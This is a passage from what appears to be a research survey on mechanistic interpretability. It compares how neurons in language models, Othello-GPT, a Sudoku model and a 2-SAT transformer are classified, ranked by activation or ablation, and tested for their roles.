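An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects to the residual stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of what it detects. A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens one thing when it detects another. The sign of the gate's similarity doesn't affect the neuron's class, because flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

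The classes cover every neuron, but 75% of the neurons in the language model Llama-3.2-3B fall into the orthogonal output class, which contains whatever fails both tests. More than 80% of the rest are conditional enrichment neurons, so the other four classes together hold less than 5% of the model's neurons. There is also no natural gap at the 0.5 cut-off, whereas there seemed to be one at the cut-off for naked-single neurons in Sudoku. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero similarity. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred somewhat above or below zero, and a different cut-off would move some of them into another class.

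To compare the two schemes, Gerstner and Schütze searched the language model OLMo-7B for prediction or suppression neurons in each of the six input-output classes. They found one for each class, all in the last few layers. A neuron's role by output therefore does not determine its input-output class. Because they deliberately picked one example per class, the six examples can't be used to estimate how common each combination is.

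Judged by output weights alone, neurons L28N4737 and L29N10900 both just promote a word. L28N4737 promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review", so it strengthens an existing prediction. L29N10900 promotes "these" when the stream points towards words like "today" or "nowadays" and does not yet contain "these", which makes sense because "these days" is a common phrase. The input-output scheme separates the two, classing L28N4737 as enrichment and L29N10900 as conditional depletion, but it doesn't show which word either neuron promotes.

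The same neuron can act as both a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron. The linear input of a gated neuron can make its activation strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output weights from the residual stream. For example, L30N10972 promotes "when" if the model is predicting an expression of time and suppresses "when" if it is not, provided in both cases that "when" is not already a likely prediction.

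A neuron's input-output class can also be misleading. L31N9634 is a depletion neuron by its weights, and its output weights point away from "again". But when "again" is a plausible next word, the gate value is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, which makes the activation negative. The negative activation reverses the direction of the output, making "again" more likely, so the neuron behaves like an enrichment neuron in those contexts.

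### When a disagreement is informative

A natural reply is that scores which measure different things should produce different rankings. On this view, researchers use activation and ablation rankings to answer different questions, and the conflict disappears once they say which question they mean.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides a good test of this reply. It uses flyvis, a network that estimates motion in films and is wired like the fruit fly's visual system. Dhawan ranked connections rather than neurons. The network has 604 classes of connection, each covering all the links from one type of cell to another. That is few enough to remove each class in turn and measure the effect directly, which Dhawan did in ten trained copies of the network for two behaviours, including reporting the direction of moving stripes.

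He replaced the signal of each removed connection in three ways: with zero, with its average on other films, or with its signal from the other behaviour. He then checked how well a gradient score predicted the measured effects. For neurons, the equivalent scores would be

to predict zero ablation: a · ∂z/∂a

to predict mean ablation: (a − ā) · ∂z/∂a

The invented neuron A gets 1.0 on the first score and 0 on the second. If the reply is right, each score should predict the effects of its own type of ablation well and those of the other type poorly.

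| Score designed for | Compared with | Spearman correlation | AUROC | Share of true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Zero | Average on other films | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Average on other films | Average on other films | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |

The correlations strongly support the reply. Over all 604 connections, the mismatched score had almost no relation to the measured effects, and matching it to the intervention restored the agreement. Among the top 100 connections by measured effect, matching raised the correlation from about 0.13 to 0.78, so the improvement doesn't come only from unimportant connections changing places near the bottom of the ranking.

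The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the most important connections. AUROC here is the chance that a connection in the true top 20 scores higher than one outside it, and it was already 0.933 with the mismatched score. But because there were 584 connections outside the top 20, an average of about 39 of them still ranked above each member of the true top 20. The matched score reduced this to about 18, though its top 20 still missed about seven of the true top 20.

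The rankings disagreed even when no gradient approximation was involved. When Dhawan compared the three sets of measured effects, their top 20 lists had only about five to seven connections in common. Each list came out the same when he repeated the measurements, so noise can't explain the disagreement. Which 20 connections are most important in this network therefore depends on what replaces a connection's signal.

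The reply doesn't cover every case. Integrated gradients also improved when Dhawan matched them to the intervention, but their correlations reached only 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviours. If a score is meant to estimate a particular effect and still disagrees with the measured effect, the estimate is inaccurate. Different scores can also agree when they concern the same effect. Feucht and colleagues used output weights to link 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to addition. When Shilov and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by activation times gradient, the top 40 included 17 of the 28, whereas a random 40 would include about 0.08 on average.

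When repeatable scores for different quantities disagree, the disagreement is informative about the neuron. High activity with no ablation effect suggests that the neuron has a backup or that later layers don't use its output. A large output weight with poor separation suggests that the neuron's contribution is constant or rarely used. The disagreement counts against a label only if the label covers both quantities. For example, the label "more active on rank 1 curves" is true of N405 whatever its output does, but the label "supports rank 1" is false.

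### What carries over to game models

The distinction between what activates a neuron and what the neuron does also applies to game models, since Lin and colleagues found it in layer 7 of the Othello model. A study that reports roles for a game model should therefore give both what activates each neuron and the sign of its effect. Dhawan's result on matched scores should also hold because it follows from arithmetic. Zero and mean ablation remove different amounts from any neuron whose average activation isn't zero.

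When Dhawan replaced connections with their average signal on the same film he was testing, sets of about four or five connections seemed able to reproduce the network's behaviour, even though most of these sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages themselves carried information about the film. In Othello, mean ablation would have a similar problem if a neuron's activation were averaged separately at each move number. A clock neuron's average at move 40 is almost the same as its actual activation at move 40, so ablating it this way would change very little, and it would rank near the bottom however much the model relied on it.

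Ranking components individually also gives little information about which set is sufficient for normal behavior. In flyvis, when only the connections with the largest true individual effects were kept and the rest were set to zero, the network needed a median of 320 of the 604 to behave normally. Maar's flipping neurons in Othello may have failed their test for a related reason, although he chose them by activity, not effect.

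The rankings probably do not disagree by the same amount in Othello-GPT as in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has about 28 times as many neurons and a far wider range of tasks, so a very active neuron in Othello-GPT may be more likely to affect the next move. But training with dropout encourages backups, which would widen the gap between how active a neuron is and how much ablating it changes the output.

Gerstner and Schütze's classes also need adjusting for Othello-GPT. Each of its GELU neurons has one vector of reading weights, and the neuron's activation can't become strongly negative. This leaves only three classes (enrichment, depletion and orthogonal output) and makes the sign of the output weights a safer guide to the neuron's effect. Their finding that enrichment is common in the early-middle layers and depletion in the last ones may not apply either, because they found that depletion neurons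 in GPT-2, which also uses GELU, appear mostly in the earlier layers.

A ranking might also change if the network were retrained. Dhawan searched 50 trained copies of flyvis for a small set of cell types that preserves the network's response to motion. The search succeeded in 25 copies, and one cell type was in every successful set, but the other members varied. Most neuron studies of Othello examine a single trained network, so the list of top neurons in each could be partly an accident of that training run.

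Othello would suit the missing experiment because a program can assign the labels. Researchers could rank the 2,048 neurons of layer 5 by mean activation, direct logit attribution, zero ablation and mean ablation, take the top 100 from each list, and describe them with the decision trees of Singh and colleagues. Two random lists of 100 would share about five neurons. Repeating each ranking on a second set of games would show how much of the disagreement is noise. If the lists shared few neurons but contained the same roles in similar proportions, the choice of ranking method would affect which neurons a study reports but not its account of how the layer works.

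## Which roles recur, and what they show about the computation

Several roles appear in more than one study of a game model, but most of these studies examine the same trained network, so the overlap is limited evidence about game models in general. The table lists the main roles and whether an intervention (an experiment that changed the model's activations) supported each label. The last two rows cover learned features, which are the units of a transcoder, and the other rows cover neurons.

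| Role | Game and study | How researchers assigned it | Support from an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a line that makes a move legal | Othello, Lin and colleagues | F1 above 0.99 | Yes, one neuron at a time |
| Detects a line that makes a move legal | Othello, Singh and colleagues | Decision tree | Yes, in groups, with a control pattern |
| Detects a cell with one candidate and raises its digits | Sudoku, Kniazev and Fijalkow | Activation gap above 3.0 | Yes, with a control cell |
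| Lowers a legal move | Othello (layer 7), Lin and colleagues | F1 above 0.99, then output weights | Yes |
| Detects the move just played | Othello, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* | Contribution to a probe direction | Attribution only |
| Updates the record of certain discs | Othello, the note on L1N421 | Contribution to a probe direction | Attribution only |
| Signals that certain discs flip | Othello, Maar | Difference in mean activation above 0.17 | The test failed |
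| Tracks the stage of the game | Othello, Lin and colleagues | Activity by move number, no stated cut-off | Not tested |
| Records the last move or the state of a square | Six-by-six Othello, Zhang | Activity of learned features | Yes, in one game |
| Records pieces, threats or target squares | Chess, Lin, Jin and colleagues | Rules for learned features, checked by a program | For some features, in one position |

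### Roles that appear in different games

Detecting a local condition is the only neuron role that researchers have found in models of two games and supported by ablation in both. In Othello, the condition is a line of three to eight squares that makes a move legal. In Sudoku, it is that a cell has only one remaining candidate, which depends on the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. Both searches started from a condition suggested by the game's rules, so they were likely to find such neurons if they existed.

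Raising or lowering a move is a role defined by a neuron's output, so the same neuron can also be a detector. The Sudoku neurons raise moves, as do the Othello pattern neurons in the middle layers. The layer-7 neurons in Othello lower legal moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities, while some attention heads in Sudoku lower illegal ones. Language models also have neurons that promote or suppress particular words, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*.

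Neurons that update the board are known only from Othello. In the Sudoku model, attention heads seem to do much of the comparable updating. But both models build a record of the board and then use it to choose moves. In Sudoku, the record of which digits are in each row, column and box takes a stable form from the fourth layer on. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited this record on 300 boards to show a cell's correct digit as already present in that cell's row, column and box. At the most sensitive layer, the logit for placing that digit in the cell fell by about 25, and the model's top choice changed in 99.7% of cases.

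Clock neurons and Zhang's similar endgame feature are also known only from Othello. The Sudoku study searched the model's last layer only for neurons that respond to the number of candidates, so the model could have clock neurons that nobody has looked for.

### One network, studied many times

Nanda, Lin and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Maar all studied Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. The note on L1N421 uses Nanda's probe directions, which would be meaningless in a network with different weights. These studies agree that layer 5 contains pattern neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on one researcher or one method. However, they don't show that a second network, trained the same way from different random starting weights, would contain such neurons.

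*othello gpt 1* (2025) identifies a further example, L5N415, from its weights. The neuron's input weights match F2 empty, F3 "theirs" and F4 "mine", and its output weights promote the move F2. The finding would count as a replication only if the network came from a separate training run.

The board record has much better support. Hazineh and colleagues found it in their own models, including one with a single layer, but didn't label individual neurons. After training a smaller Othello model, He and colleagues found a feature for flipped discs in it, and Zhang also used a separate model. These two studies describe learned features, so neither repeats a neuron label.

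None of the game studies in the table reports labelling neurons again in a model trained from another random seed. Doing so would require more than looking up the same neuron numbers, because neuron order within a layer is arbitrary and L5N1393 in a second network would have no special connection to L5N1393 in the first.

### Neurons that match across models

Research on language and vision models gives some idea of what to expect. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same data through pairs of independently trained models, using about 10 million tokens of text for language models. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other, and called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's closest match.

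The number of matches grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons:

number of matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a 50-fold increase in neurons, from about 40,000 in the smallest language model to 2 million in the largest, would give only 7 to 15 times as many matches. Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no consistent trend.

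Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition among features for neurons. The most useful features get their own neurons, which are easy to match across networks. Less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. The matched neurons also become more selective as models grow.

It is unclear how well this explanation applies to Othello-GPT, because it assumes that a model has more features than neurons. Lin and colleagues suspect that their model is much too large for its task, so it may have more neurons than it needs. Two Othello models could then both have pattern neurons for every move but divide the lines among those neurons differently. One might have a neuron for two diagonals that make C5 legal, while the other might have separate neurons that each pair one of those diagonals with a row. The pattern-neuron role would recur in both models even though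 few individual neurons matched.

Matched neurons could also have different roles. Rosetta neurons are matched by activity, so a neuron that raises C5 in one model could be paired with one that lowers C5 in the other. A comparison of Othello models should therefore count roles as well as matches and check the sign of each neuron's effect.

### Many local rules or one algorithm?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of independent heuristics", local rules that are usually right, though they don't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. As evidence, they say that the rule for L1N421 doesn't carry over when shifted to other squares, and that in layers 0 to 4 the probe's estimate for a square often rises and falls several times before it settles, as it would if the model were adding up many imperfect rules.

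One commenter on their post objected that any fast parallel computation can look like this. The commenter's example was a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps. The circuit works out every carry at once, rather than from right to left as people do. A carry reaches a given place if both digits are 1 at some place to its right and every place in between has at least one 1. For two eight-digit numbers, this takes 36 separate checks. Someone who examined the checks one at a time might see 36 unrelated rules, although they are all cases of the same rule.

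Othello's legality rule has almost the same form. A move is legal if the player has a disc further along a line and the opponent has a disc on every square in between. A short program with loops over squares, directions and distances can generate all 960 usable patterns. A network that used a separate neuron to check each pattern would therefore be running a short algorithm.

The commenter also noted that circuit theory defines uniformity for a family of circuits, which is uniform if one program can generate the circuit for every input size. But Othello-GPT handles only one board size, and any single circuit has a program that generates it, if only by listing its parts. For one network, the relevant test is whether the shortest description of its rules is much shorter than the list of rules.

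A transformer trained on 2-SAT shows how this can happen. A 2-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause joins two conditions with "or". Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, which allows 32 choices. They found 34 neurons that matter for the answer. Each responds to formulas that certain choices satisfy, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable". Together the neurons carry out a short algorithm that tries every choice and answers yes if any of them works. The individual neurons are less tidy, since their sets of choices overlap and some choices lower a neuron's activation.

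A commenter also objected that the model can't have a separate component that works out all the flips, because the component would need its own earlier results as input. At move 40, layer 5 can read only what the model had computed for move 39 by the end of layer 4, so a transformer can't pass a finished board from one move to the next. A general rule for all squares wouldn't clearly save anything either, since the model would still have to apply it at every square within the same pass.

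One author replied that this was plausible. He had also tried to work out the best algorithm for the architecture, and thought that heuristics, with attention gathering information across moves, were very reasonable and might be close to the best possible approach. One guess in the same discussion was that a model given the board directly would learn an exact algorithm, because the difficult part for Othello-GPT is fitting up to 60 steps into eight layers. Training such a model would show how much of the apparent disorder comes from having to reconstruct the board.

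Maar's measurements support parts of both objections. The attention heads' patterns hardly vary between games, so information follows nearly fixed routes, as in a circuit. In each layer, the board record is very accurate up to a certain move and gets worse after that. The model therefore finishes boards from early in the game in its early layers. It can reuse some of them when processing later moves, but it still has to account for all the moves since.

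The two stages of the computation probably need different answers. Pattern neurons fit a short algorithm well, because each line they check makes the move legal. L1N421 fits it poorly, because it sometimes pushes the board record in the wrong direction, whereas no check in the adding circuit is ever wrong. Maar's failed test also supports this view, since he looked for neurons that follow exact rules for flips, and approximate rules like that of L1N421 could easily fail such a test. So the case for heuristics is stronger for the board than for the choice of moves, although it rests largely on one neuron and 50 games.

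A better test of L1N421 would use the symmetry of the game. Rotating the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it across either long diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged. The rule for A4 therefore has three exact counterparts at other edges, and a model with a compact description should have neurons for them too. Shifting the rule to another column is a less suitable test because the rule relies on the centre squares of its own column being occupied from the start.

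### What the interventions establish

A claim that a neuron has a role can mean four things, each harder to establish than the last:

1. The neuron's activity correlates with a condition.
2. Changing its activity changes the output in the way that the label predicts.
3. The model needs the neuron, or its group, for a certain behaviour.
4. Together with the other labelled neurons, it is sufficient for that behaviour.

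A group of neurons can meet the fourth standard even if no single member meets the third, because members can replace one another.

The evidence for the clock neurons supports only the first claim. The evidence for L1N421 goes a little further, since attribution shows what it adds to the board record, but nobody has reported switching it off. For L5N1393, the evidence supports the second claim in one pair of games, but the third claim fails there because removing the neuron did little damage.

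The second claim holds across many games for the Othello pattern neurons, including those in layer 7 that make moves less likely. When Singh and colleagues switched off all the neurons matching a pattern, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases for the 48 outer squares, compared with 7.9% for the control pattern. Yet the move stayed among the top N, where N is the number of legal moves, in 99.8% of cases. The model therefore sometimes needs these neurons to give a move its proper probability, but almost never to rank it above illegal moves. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms they have not identified predict the same moves.

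The evidence on the naked-single neurons in Sudoku supports the third claim only for a narrow behaviour, choosing a particular cell when two naked singles are available. The model doesn't need these neurons to find the digit, because earlier layers nearly always rank it first. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test whether the 91 neurons are sufficient for any behaviour on their own.

Maar's flipping neurons are the only case in the table where someone kept the labelled neurons and removed the others in the same layer, and the kept neurons weren't enough on their own. Singh and colleagues ran a different test, replacing neurons with their decision trees across several layers at a time. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons, or setting them to their averages, caused a sharp drop, especially in layers 5 and 6. The paper describes replacing neurons in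 entire layers, but they replaced only those whose trees had an R² above 0.7. The other neurons and all the attention heads worked as usual. The trees are therefore good substitutes for the neurons they describe, but the test doesn't show that those neurons are enough to choose legal moves.

The 2-SAT study comes closer to the fourth claim. Palumbo and colleagues replaced the model's computation up to the last MLP's neurons with their own description. They set each of the 34 neurons to 2 if it should be active under its rule and to 0 otherwise, set all the other neurons to 0, and replaced the rest of the residual stream with its average. With rules from decision trees, the model's answer changed for at most about 1.3% of formulas. With smaller activations instead of 2, it changed for up to 25%. The rules are therefore sufficient only if the neurons respond more strongly than they often do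 in the real model.

Their results also show why a correct output is not enough to confirm the labels. The decision trees got at least one of the 34 neurons wrong for about 18% of formulas. A simpler set of rules, which listed only the choices that activate each neuron, did so for about 31%. Yet with the simpler rules, the model's answer changed for only 0.3% of formulas, less often than with the more accurate trees. One active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about another often makes no difference.

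Mistakes could go unnoticed in an Othello model in the same way, because several pattern neurons can support the same move. Lin and colleagues planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they found, which would test the fourth claim directly. The test should compare the rebuilt neurons' activations with those of the original neurons, as well as check that the moves are legal.
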